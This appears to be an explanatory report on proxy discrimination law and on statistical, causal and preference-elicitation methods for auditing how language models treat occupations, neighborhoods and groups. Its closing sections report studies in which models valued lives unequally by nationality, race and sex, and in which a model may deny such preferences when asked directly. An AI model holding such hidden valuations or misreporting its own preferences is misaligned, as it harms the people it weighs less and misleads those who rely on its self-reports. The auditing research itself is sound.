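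Sometimes a law's effect alone is enough to show intentional discrimination. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), Alabama had redrawn the boundary of Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided figure that removed nearly all of the city's Black voters and none of its white ones. The law mentioned only geography, but race was the only plausible explanation for the new shape.

A claimant does not have to show that race was the only motive, or even the main one. Once the claimant proves that race was a motivating factor, the government must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. For a decision involving a language model, useful documents would include the employer's instructions to the model, the employer's emails about choosing it and the results of earlier tests. If an employer that had always ignored addresses told its model to weigh them soon after applications from Black candidates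 increased, both the timing and the departure from past practice would count against the employer.

### The European line

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, put much less weight on purpose. Casemine's *Sex-Based Discrimination in Public Facility Access* describes how Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people of pensionable age. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so his wife paid nothing and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners, and nobody suggested that it disliked men.

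The Lords ruled for James by three votes to two. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* summarizes the decision as holding that intention and motive are irrelevant, and that the test is whether the claimant would have received the same treatment but for his sex. The council would have let a 61-year-old woman in free, so it had discriminated directly.

That test works well when the category and the characteristic match exactly, as they did in *James* because the pension statute set different ages for men and women. It is less helpful in *Feeney*, because a man in Helen Feeney's position might or might not have been a veteran. Later British cases have required an exact match before treating a neutral criterion as direct discrimination. A model's preference for software developers over home health aides would not meet that requirement, because some aides are men and some developers are women.

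The district in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) was also an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. Most of its residents were Roma, but the shopkeeper who complained about the electricity meters being mounted high up was not. Bulgaria's equality commission first called the practice indirect discrimination and then, after a court annulled that decision, direct discrimination. The Court of Justice held that it was direct if the company had introduced or kept the high meters for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The distinction matters because European law allows hardly any justification for direct race discrimination.

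Some evidence suggested that the company acted because of ethnicity. It mounted meters out of reach only in Roma districts. It blamed illegal connections and tampering, but withdrew its requests for an expert report and witnesses, saying that everyone knew about the problem. EU Law Analysis (2015) reports that the company denied any racial motive, while the shopkeeper argued that the pattern should shift the burden of proof. The Court of Justice ruled that if the Bulgarian judges found enough evidence to presume discrimination, the company would have to prove that ethnicity was not the reason.

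This is close to what Justice Marshall wanted in *Feeney*. But under *Arlington Heights*, the burden shifts only after the claimant has proved a discriminatory purpose, so a claimant who can show a suspicious pattern but not the reason for it has a stronger case in Europe. The Bulgarian court never had to decide because, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed before judgment to move the meters to an acceptable height.

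### Competing definitions of a proxy

In 2020, the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a test that does not depend on anyone's purpose. As Hellman (2025) summarizes it in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information but whose algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members are more likely to carry the gene. Among people with the same genetic risk, membership would not help the insurer predict claims.

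Suppose an employer trains a language model on supervisors' ratings of past employees. As in the shortlisting example, 80% of the former developers are men and 80% of the former aides are women. The ratings could come from either of two workplaces.

| Workplace and previous job | Men rated good | Women rated good | Everyone rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: former developers | 70% | 40% | 64% |
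| A: former aides | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| B: former developers | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| B: former aides | 46% | 46% | 46% |

In workplace A, supervisors rate men higher regardless of their previous job, so a previous job predicts the rating only because it indicates the employee's sex. In workplace B, former developers get higher ratings than other employees of the same sex. Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, the previous job is a proxy in A but not in B. Yet a model given only the previous jobs and ratings gets the same figures in both workplaces, 64% and 46%, and would learn the same preference. An auditor would need to know the employees' sex to tell the workplaces apart.

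US lenders work with a similar idea. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy also requires a feature to predict the outcome only through its link to a group, and that lenders often remove suspected proxies to reduce the risk of disparate treatment claims. Sharma objects that, under this definition, whether a feature is a proxy depends on the prediction task. An occupation could be a proxy when a model predicts performance ratings but not when it predicts salary demands.

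Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has a different objection. A lending algorithm that never receives race might reject applicants from certain zip codes and so exclude many Black and Latino borrowers. Because zip code also indicates wealth and income, it would still predict repayment among people of the same race, so it would not count as a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition as Hellman summarizes it. That seems wrong to anyone who considers this a clear example of a proxy for race. But Prince and Schwarcz's own wording is looser. It covers practices that are useful at least in part because of their disparate impact, which might include using the zip code.

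The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson argues that a feature is a proxy when past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. This account fits the zip code better, but it probably doesn't cover the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's support even in a society that had never mistreated them. The approach in *Feeney* covers neither example, because nobody chose either feature in order to exclude a group.

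Michael Carl Tschantz's 2022 survey, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that definitions of the term are based on statistical associations, causal effects or intentions. An auditor of a language model would need different evidence for each type. Statistical definitions require data about real people. A causal definition might require experiments on the model, and one based on intention might require records of what the model's developer and users wanted.

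Hellman thinks that how people use the word "proxy" cannot by itself settle its definition. Calling a feature a proxy, in the sense that matters, means concluding that we should treat it as if it were the protected trait. Using it would then need the same strong justification as using race or sex, though it would not always be wrong. Which features deserve this treatment depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits.

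Hellman's own answer is that unequal treatment by race or sex is especially likely to demean people. She counts Wellesley, a women's college, as a proxy because marking down its graduates expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Zip code is a less clear case, but lenders' history of refusing Black neighborhoods gives it a racial meaning. By this standard, a model's low rating of a famously Black neighborhood would more plausibly count as proxy discrimination than its low rating of home health aides. However, people disagree about what a category expresses, and Hellman does not offer a way to measure it.

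### Whose intent counts when a model decides?

The legal concept of intent fits the people who build and use a model better than it fits the model itself. A developer could intentionally train a model to favor white neighborhoods, but the preferences described so far mostly came from text that developers collected for other reasons. The company that deploys the model makes more specific choices, including what to ask it and which data fields to give it. A landlord who told a model to prefer applicants from certain districts to keep Black tenants out would be discriminating intentionally, even though the instruction named only districts.

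The harder case is a model that infers an applicant's race from an address and lowers the score because of that inference, without anyone having asked it to. Researchers can look for such a mechanism in the model's internal activity. Hellman's discussion shows why people will disagree about whether this is intentional discrimination. On what she calls the reasons view, a decision maker discriminates by race only by taking race as a reason to act. A machine learning system has no reasons of its own, so it could rarely discriminate in this sense unless a person directed it to. She leaves open, however, whether some of its processes might be close enough to acting for a reason.

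On the causes view, which Hellman prefers, it is enough that race caused the worse treatment. She imagines a recruiter named Jack who sincerely rejects racial bias but unconsciously sees a Black candidate as less qualified. Jack discriminates on the causes view but not on the reasons view, and much the same would be true of a model that inferred race and marked the applicant down. This comparison seems persuasive about what happened to the applicant, but it does not establish that the employer had the purpose *Feeney* requires, particularly if the employer did not know about the inference.

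An employer that learned of the inference and kept using the model would be easier to criticize, but in *Feeney*, Massachusetts's knowledge of its rule's effects was not enough to establish intentional discrimination. The applicant's best reply might be that the rule in *Feeney* actually sorted people by veteran status. A model that infers people's race and acts on it is sorting them by race, even if race is not among its inputs. The employer would then be knowingly using a racial classification rather than tolerating the side effects of a neutral one.

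### Choosing a neutral category to help a group

The same distinction between purpose and side effect is now disputed when institutions use neutral criteria to increase diversity. In a memorandum of July 29, 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi told organizations that receive federal funds that neutral criteria can be unlawful proxies. Her examples, which Hellman quotes, are "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting. Bondi reads federal law as prohibiting such criteria when an organization adopts or uses them in order to help or harm people because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. The memorandum is guidance, so courts do not have to adopt her reading.

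The argument that using a proxy to help a disadvantaged group is intentional discrimination starts from *Feeney*. Suppose a university gives extra credit to applicants whose parents did not attend college because it expects this to admit more Black and Latino students. It has chosen the criterion because of its link to race, and other applicants lose out because places are limited. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended most race-based admissions and warned universities against doing indirectly what they could not do directly. On this argument, a university may not use a proxy for race to admit more Black students, just as a landlord may not use one to exclude Black tenants.

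The case against Bondi's reading is that *Feeney* prohibits choosing a policy because of its adverse effects on a group, and wanting to include one group is different from wanting to harm another. A university can give the same preference to first-generation students of every race. Hellman adds that selecting students by race is much more likely to demean them than selecting them by first-generation status, so she would not treat that status as if it were race. Bondi's reading also fits awkwardly with disparate impact law, which encourages employers to replace a harmful practice with a less discriminatory alternative. Employers that do so usually choose the alternative partly because of its effect on a group.

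*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, supports the second position. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exams and reserved places for the top students at each public middle school. The new process also considered family income and other circumstances, but evaluators were not told an applicant's race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%, and a group of parents and others sued.

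The judges upheld the policy by two votes to one. Asian American students made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers, so they still did better than the average applicant. The majority also found no evidence that the board had set out to harm them, and held that seeking more diversity through neutral criteria was not such a purpose. The dissenting judge instead compared the results with those under the old process, which showed a severe drop in offers to Asian American students. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito objected that the majority's reasoning would permit intentional discrimination against any group that continued to do relatively well.

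Whether changing how a language model treats a proxy counts as intentional discrimination may depend largely on what the user changes. An employer that instructed a model to favor residents of mostly Black neighborhoods in order to hire more Black people would be doing the kind of geographic targeting that Bondi describes. An employer that removed addresses because they were irrelevant to the job would have a much stronger defense, even if it had first noticed the problem in an audit by race, because the removal would take away an unsupported advantage without giving any neighborhood a new one. But a court that fully accepted Bondi's reading might still ask whether the employer would have removed the addresses if the audit had shown a different group losing out.

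## How strongly must a category track a group to count as a proxy?

US lenders have faced this question for decades, but regulators have never said how high a correlation with a protected characteristic is too high. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on lending models. Lenders typically ask whether each field in a model has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates highly with a protected characteristic. Many then sort the fields into green, yellow and red lists, ban the red ones from their models and study the yellow ones further.

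European courts have not set a number either. They treat the use of a neutral criterion as direct discrimination if the criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, conclude from the case law that a statistical link is probably not enough, and that the characteristic has to determine whether the criterion applies. Pregnancy is linked closely enough to sex to qualify, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that country of birth is not linked closely enough to ethnic origin, because people born in one country can belong to different ethnic groups.

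Occupations and neighborhoods will rarely meet that standard. They are proxies only to some degree, and computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure that degree.

### Predicting the group from the other fields

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposes a test that requires no access to the decision maker's model. An auditor trains a program to guess each applicant's sex from the other fields in the application. If even the best program guesses badly, no model restricted to those fields can treat men and women very differently.

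The balanced error rate measures how well a person's group can be guessed from the category. It is the average of the error rates for the two groups. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and perfect guessing gives 0. In the shortlisting example, 80 of the 100 men are developers and 80 of the 100 women are aides, so the best guess is that every developer is a man and every aide is a woman. This is wrong for 20% of each sex, so the balanced error rate is 0.20.

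The measure connects to the four-fifths guideline because a shortlist can itself serve as a guess. Suppose the auditor guesses that everyone on the shortlist is a man and everyone else a woman. Write *β* for the women's shortlisting rate. At a selection rate ratio of exactly 0.8, the men's rate is 1.25*β*, and the gap between the rates is 0.25*β*. Then:

- balanced error rate of the shortlist as a guess = (1 − gap) / 2
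- balanced error rate at a ratio of 0.8 = (1 − 0.25*β*) / 2 = 1/2 − *β*/8

In the example, *β* is 0.36, so the second formula gives 0.455. The actual gap is 0.18, so the first formula gives 0.41. This is below 0.455 because the shortlist fails the guideline. If no program could guess applicants' sex from these fields with an error of 0.455 or less, no model using them could shortlist at least 36% of the women and still fail the guideline.

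The test is not very informative when an employer selects very few people. A model that shortlisted 2% of men and 1% of women would have a ratio of 0.5, but its balanced error rate would be 0.495, barely better than chance.

A more basic limitation is that a field can predict group membership without affecting a model's output. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well group membership can be recovered from a field, from proxy use, which is whether a model's output depends on that field. For example, a photograph of a face usually reveals skin color, but a face recognition system need not treat anyone worse because of it.

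### Association and influence together

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) count a step in a model's calculation as a proxy only if it is strongly associated with the protected group and influences the output. A person must then judge whether that use is acceptable, because no calculation can determine what counts as a business necessity.

They illustrate the definition with a bank that knows applicants' zip codes, some mostly white and some mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the white zip codes, it is using a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban, the zip code still affects the decision, but the bank's criterion is unrelated to race. Another bank favors the white zip codes but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its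 offers may then show no overall association with race, although one step of the calculation still uses a proxy for race.

A step in a model's calculation counts as a proxy for a group only if its result predicts group membership and group membership predicts its result. Tschantz (2022) explains this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but knowing someone's sex does not reveal their locker number. On this definition, the locker number is not a proxy for sex, but a calculation that uses it to work out which locker room the person uses is a proxy. Without the two-way requirement, most models would count as using a proxy, because a large enough set of inputs can predict almost any characteristic.

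Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the definition to models that add up weighted inputs. They call any part of that sum a component and measure it in two ways:

- association = the squared correlation between the component and group membership
- influence = the variance of the component / the variance of the model's output

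A component is a proxy if its association with the group and its influence on the model's output both reach thresholds that the auditor chooses. The paper advises against setting either threshold much above 0.05. In the shortlisting example, the correlation between occupation and sex is 0.6, so the association, which is the square of the correlation, is 0.36. If the model scored applicants on occupation alone, the influence would be 1, and occupation would easily count as a proxy.

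An auditor may also exempt an input whose use seems justified. When Yeom and colleagues approximated a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting, they exempted gang membership, a plausible cause of violence. No remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033.

Some choice of this kind is unavoidable, because a category's association with a group and its influence on a model's output can both be high for a harmless reason. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle cell allele, which is more common in some racial groups than others. If a model used the test to predict sickle cell disease, the test would be associated with race and would influence the prediction. But the test predicts the disease because the allele causes it, so calling the test a proxy for race seems wrong.

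### Drawing the causes

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, tried to capture such reasons in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Here is one for an employer's model that sees applicants' first names and occupations:

```
          +--> first name --+
          |                 |
   sex ---+                 +--> model's score
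          |                 |
          +--> occupation --+
```

Someone then has to label the variables between sex and the score. A proxy variable is one that sex influences and that should not affect the score, such as a first name. A resolving variable is also influenced by sex, but in a way we accept as nondiscriminatory. The standard example is department choice in graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments, though within departments women did slightly better. If we accept department choice as a resolving variable, the overall gap does not count as discrimination.

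Occupation could be labeled either a proxy or a resolving variable. If it is given neither label, whether its effect on the score is acceptable depends on the viewpoint. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, any path from sex to the score is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, so a path through unlabeled occupation is suspect. Under the benevolent viewpoint, that path is acceptable because only paths through a proxy are ruled out.

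Once someone has labeled a proxy, a model avoids discriminating by it if setting the proxy to different values leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. For first names:

- P(score | do(name = Emily)) = P(score | do(name = Greg))

The "do" means that the auditor assigns the name, rather than comparing people who already have those names and may differ in other ways. The test also counts the effects of that change on other features. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Computer science students start programming earlier, so changing the subject would still change the score by changing the applicant's experience. An auditor who edited only the subject would miss that effect.

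The main drawback of the causal approach is that the auditor needs the right causal diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that statistics about people's characteristics, outcomes and scores cannot in general show whether the path from sex to the score is acceptable, because different diagrams can produce identical data. Their definition also leaves out some familiar proxies. Tschantz considers an employer that tries to avoid workers with high medical costs by requiring everyone to be willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both low costs and willingness, but neither causes the other, so the requirement is not a proxy under the causal definition, even though the employer uses it as one.

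### Sharma's test

In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test of proxy capacity that needs no causal diagram and no access to a model. It checks one field against one group at a time:

1. Divide the field into regions. Each occupation or neighborhood can be its own region, while a number such as income needs ranges, for example ten with equal numbers of people.
2. Calculate the share of people in each region who belong to the group. The highest share is the field's proxy capacity.
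3. Choose how strong the evidence of group membership must be, and convert it into a threshold for that group.
4. Flag the field if its proxy capacity reaches the threshold.

The conversion in the third step uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability. Write *π* for the group's base rate, meaning its share of everyone in the data. Before we know someone's occupation, the odds that they belong to the group are *π* / (1 − *π*). Learning the occupation multiplies those odds by *B*, the strength of the evidence. *B* is the share of group members who have that occupation divided by the share of everyone else who does. Turning the new odds back into a probability gives the threshold:

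- *T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

A simpler rule would flag any region in which at least 95% of people belong to the group, but it would require far stronger evidence for small groups. A 95% share means odds of 19 to 1. To reach those odds, *B* must be at least 19 for a group that makes up half the population, where the starting odds are even, and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, where they are 3 to 97. The table compares this rule with thresholds that hold *B* constant.

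| Group's base rate | *B* needed to reach 95% | Threshold if *B* = 19 | Threshold if *B* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% | 11% |
| 13% | 127 | 74% | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% | 80% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% | 94% |

If a group makes up 3% of a city but 60% of one neighborhood, its members are nearly 50 times as likely as other people to live there. A 95% rule would still not count the neighborhood as a proxy for the group.

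In the shortlisting example, 80% of aides are women, compared with 50% of applicants. The odds of being a woman rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so *B* is 4. For a group that is 13% of the population, the same *B* gives a threshold of about 37%. Living in a neighborhood where 37% of residents belong to that group is therefore as strong evidence of membership as working as an aide is of being a woman, even though most of the neighborhood's residents are outside the group.

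Whether a *B* of 4 makes the aide's job a proxy depends on the threshold. Sharma mostly uses 19 for illustration, which the job would not meet. Another example uses 3, a conventional minimum for evidence worth reporting, which the job would exceed. Sharma lets each organization choose its threshold and suggests fields that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This is practical, but it lets existing practice help set the standard for judging that practice.

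The choice of *B* also has commercial consequences, because a higher *B* flags fewer fields. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. These interests do not affect the algebra, but they are a reason for someone other than the lender to choose *B*.

A preference can also do little harm even when proxy capacity is high. In the earlier version of the example with very few aides, *B* would still be 4, although the group gap was under one percentage point. An auditor needs the composition gap to estimate the disparity and *B* to judge how much an occupation reveals about one person.

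### Concentrations that averages miss

Sharma looks for the highest share because measures that average over everyone can miss a small range of values where the group is concentrated. Correlation, for instance, mainly detects steady trends. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but about 83% of a cluster in the middle of the field's range, which contained a tenth of the records. The correlation between the field and group membership was only 0.02, because people on either side of the cluster were equally unlikely to belong to the group.

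Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It can detect patterns of any shape, but it still gives little weight to rare values. Sharma tested a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, in which 33% of people were women. Among the 242 people who worked in private household service, 94% were women. It was the only occupation the test flagged at a *B* of 19, yet its mutual information with sex was 0.004, where 0 means no relationship.

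Mutual information can also mislead about which values of a category reveal group membership. In the same data, being born in the United States scored higher for the Asian and Pacific Islander group than being born in the Philippines, even though only 1% of US-born people belonged to that group, compared with 95% of those born in the Philippines. US birth scored higher because it made membership unlikely for a very large number of people.

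Searching for the highest share can mislead because small samples produce extreme shares by chance. If an employer had one applicant from each neighborhood, every neighborhood would be either 0% or 100% Black. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each share and correcting for the number of regions tested. Even then, the result applies only to the population tested. Tschantz imagines a field that has no correlation with a group worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A company that sells one model everywhere would have to decide which of these populations matters.

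### Several fields, and free text

Fields that don't identify a group individually can still do so in combination. Weerts and colleagues describe a boys' school that later began admitting girls. Attending the school does not prove that someone is male, and neither does being over a certain age, but anyone who attended and is over that age must be a man.

Several weak associations can also combine into a strong one. Suppose three fields each have a *B* of 3 for women and are unrelated to one another among people of the same sex. The odds that someone with all three is a woman would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the base odds, which would raise a base rate of 50% to a probability of 96%. If the required *B* were 19, the combination would count as a proxy even though no single field would.

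Yeom and colleagues built a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities and found that a combination of its inputs tracked race more closely than any single input did. They measured race as the difference between the Black and white shares of each community's population. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with this measure, while a component that combined 58 of the 90 inputs reached 0.85.

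Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, call a field a proxy if, in some context set by the other fields, it lets someone deduce group membership. In the German credit data they use, no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so anyone who knows that a single borrower wants a car loan can deduce that the borrower is a man. But this pattern might not hold in a larger sample, and a dataset with many fields has so many contexts that a field will reveal the group in some of them by chance. Tschantz warns that such flexibility allows "proxy fishing", in which an auditor can call almost any field a proxy.

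All of these methods assume that someone can list the fields. A language model might instead receive a cover letter that mentions a job, a church and a children's soccer team, and the writing style may also suggest the writer's background. An auditor can easily delete the word "women's" from a résumé and see whether the score changes. Weerts and colleagues point out that it is much harder to produce a version that differs only in subtle signs of gender, such as writing style.

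Sharma suggests treating the whole text as one field and training a classifier to estimate the probability that its author belongs to a group, but reports no results for this. Such a classifier would measure only how well the text can predict the author's group. To show that the language model used that information, an auditor would still have to change the text or examine the model's internal activity.

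### When nobody has recorded race

Every test of proxy capacity requires data on who belongs to the group, but most lenders are wary of asking customers their race. They can instead estimate it from a customer's surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. According to Black and colleagues, many lenders rely on this method, and a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau white paper describing it gave them some confidence that they could use it.

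The method uses the same arithmetic as Sharma's threshold. Suppose, ignoring other groups, that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. If Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighborhood, the odds that the applicant is Black rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Analysts then add up these probabilities to estimate how many Black people are in each region of a field.

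The errors tend to hide proxies. Sharma imagines an estimator that gives every group member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. In a region where 95% of people truly belong to the group, the estimated share would be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. With a base rate of 50% and a required *B* of 19, the threshold is 95%, so the test would miss the region. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 86%, the expected estimate for such a region.

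The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the field under test, which might not be true for occupations. If the Black members of a well-paid profession mostly live in white neighborhoods, the method will underestimate the probability that they are Black, and the profession will seem to have fewer Black members than it does.

The assumption fails for neighborhoods because the address is one of the inputs to the estimate of race. A white resident of a mostly Black neighborhood gets a higher estimated probability of being Black just for living there, so using these estimates to test whether neighborhood indicates race is partly circular. An auditor could instead use census figures for each neighborhood's racial makeup, but the people who apply for a loan or a job may differ from the residents as a whole. The most reliable solution is to ask a sample of applicants to report their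 race.

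## How can a language model's preferences among categories be measured?

Researchers have to test a model to measure how strongly it prefers some occupations over others, while labor statistics can show how unevenly men and women fill those occupations. The tests include direct ratings, forced choices, invented case descriptions and realistic tasks, and a model that looks even-handed on one test can look heavily biased on another.

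### Direct ratings

An auditor can ask a model to rate each category separately, as Nguyen and Lin did with the safety of neighborhoods. Before it writes anything, a model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An auditor who can see these probabilities can calculate an average rating instead of recording a single answer. Suppose a model gives a neighborhood a 4 with probability 0.2, a 6 with probability 0.5 and a 7 with probability 0.3:

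- expected rating = 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.9

An expected rating calculated from the probabilities of the first token can reveal differences that single answers would hide, since two neighborhoods might both get a 6 most of the time even if only one has an expected rating of 6.2. But the first token doesn't always predict the full answer. A model might be about to write "I can't rate neighborhoods", and some models split the number 10 into two tokens, so a 10 looks like a 1 at first. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, read the ratings from the written answers instead, because earlier research had found these more reliable.

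Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. They also reversed the order of the answer options, which should make no difference. Llama 3.1 8B kept the same answer on only 28% of the racism items, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19% of the sexism items. No model kept more than 91% of its answers on any questionnaire. If an auditor uses only one version of a rating scale, the results may therefore reflect the order of the options as much as the model's preferences.

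### Forced choices

When asked to rate occupations, a model may give almost all of them a 7 or an 8, which leaves little to compare. Forced choices avoid this by making the model pick between two options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used this method on 23 models. The researchers described two states of the world, A and B, asked the model which one it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. They generally asked each question ten times and showed the options in both orders.

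The order of the options matters most when a model has no clear preference. GPT-4o then tended to choose A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B, whatever the letters stood for. If a model always chooses the same letter, averaging over both orders gives an even split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right result, because always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that scores based on the averaged answers predicted a model's other choices better. Still, an auditor should report the results for each order as well as the average, since a preference that appears in only one order is weak evidence that the model favors one category over another.

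Forced choices measure how reliably a model picks an option, not how strongly it prefers that option. A model might choose one neighborhood over another every time, whether it rates that neighborhood slightly higher or much higher.

### Vignettes and realistic tasks

A vignette is a short description of an invented case. In a factorial design, the auditor varies several features and tests every combination of them. Suppose a model scores rental applicants from 1 to 10, and the auditor varies their occupation and current neighborhood:

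| | Lives in Hillcrest | Lives in Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 8 | 7 |
| Home health aide | 6 | 3 |

Developers average 7.5 and aides 4.5, a difference of three points. But living in Riverside lowers a developer's score by one point and an aide's by three. An auditor who compared the neighborhoods using only developers would badly underestimate the penalty.

Combining ten occupations, ten neighborhoods, five incomes and four wordings produces 2,000 vignettes before any repetition, and some will be implausible, such as an aide who earns $300,000. If the vignettes omit income, the model may guess it from the occupation, and the measured effect of being an aide then includes the effect of seeming poor. Running the test both with and without a stated income helps separate the two effects.

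In a realistic task, the model does something users actually ask for, such as shortlisting applicants from full résumés or planning a move, and the auditor records which categories the model favors. These tests most closely resemble the situations in which harm could occur, but details unrelated to the categories can also change the result. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had a large effect, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had a much smaller one. Similarly, a test of neighborhoods that always features a young couple looking for nightlife would partly measure the model's response to the couple.

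### Turning choices into a scale

A model's pairwise choices are noisy and sometimes contradict one another. A random-utility model handles this by assuming that each option's score varies from one comparison to the next, and that the option with the higher score at that moment wins. Mazeika and colleagues used a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If *μ* is an option's average score and *σ*² its variance, then:

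- P(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose developers have an average score of 0.8 and aides 0.2, and both variances are 0.5. The square root of their sum is then 1, and the model should choose developers with probability Φ(0.6) = 0.73. In practice, the auditor works backward from the observed choices, using a computer to search for the scores that best reproduce them.

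The fitted scores predict how often the model will choose one occupation over another, and these predictions can be wrong. If janitors have an average score of −0.4 and the same variance, the model should prefer aides to janitors 73% of the time and developers to janitors 88% of the time. If it chooses janitors over developers half the time, a single scale doesn't describe its preferences. Researchers therefore test the scores on choices that weren't used to fit them. In Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), scores fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of these held-back choices on average.

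Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions, so the scores show only how categories compare with one another. A model might still describe the lowest-scoring neighborhood favorably.

Comparing every pair takes many queries when there are many categories. The 186 neighborhoods in Nguyen and Lin's study would form 17,205 pairs, and each pair would need to be presented in both orders several times. Mazeika and colleagues make fewer comparisons by fitting scores to a small initial sample of pairs, then concentrating on pairs whose options have similar scores or have appeared in few comparisons.

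### Exchange rates

If the options contain quantities, the scores can also show how many units of one outcome a model treats as equal in value to one unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the scores for each good, such as lives saved in a particular country:

- *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the quantity, *a* is how strongly the model responds to larger numbers, and *b* is the score for a single unit. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 10 to 100. Mazeika and colleagues left out goods that the curve fitted poorly.

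Suppose that *a* is 0.5 for both nurses and mechanics saved from an illness, while *b* is 1.0 for nurses and 0.2 for mechanics. To find how many mechanics equal one nurse, set the two scores equal:

- 0.5 × ln *N* + 0.2 = 1.0
- ln *N* = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6
- *N* = e^1.6 ≈ 5

The model would be indifferent between saving one nurse and saving about five mechanics. This exchange rate is very sensitive to *a*. If *a* were 0.1 and nothing else changed, ln *N* would be 8 and the rate would be almost 3,000. A huge exchange rate may therefore mean that the number of people has little effect on a model's choices, rather than that the model has an enormous preference for one group. If *a* differs between the two groups, the rate also depends on how many people are at stake.

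Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both well above those in the United States. They note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger arctotherium (2025) reran the experiment that October on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. Most of the models valued white lives far below others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at one-eighth of a Black life and one-eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5 treated most groups equally but valued white lives at one-twentieth of the rest. Most models also preferred saving women to saving men, with GPT-5 Mini doing so by 4.35 to 1. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to treating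 races and sexes equally.

GPT-4o's ranking of countries was not typical of the newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, the nationality it ranked highest, only 33% more than the French, whom it ranked lowest.

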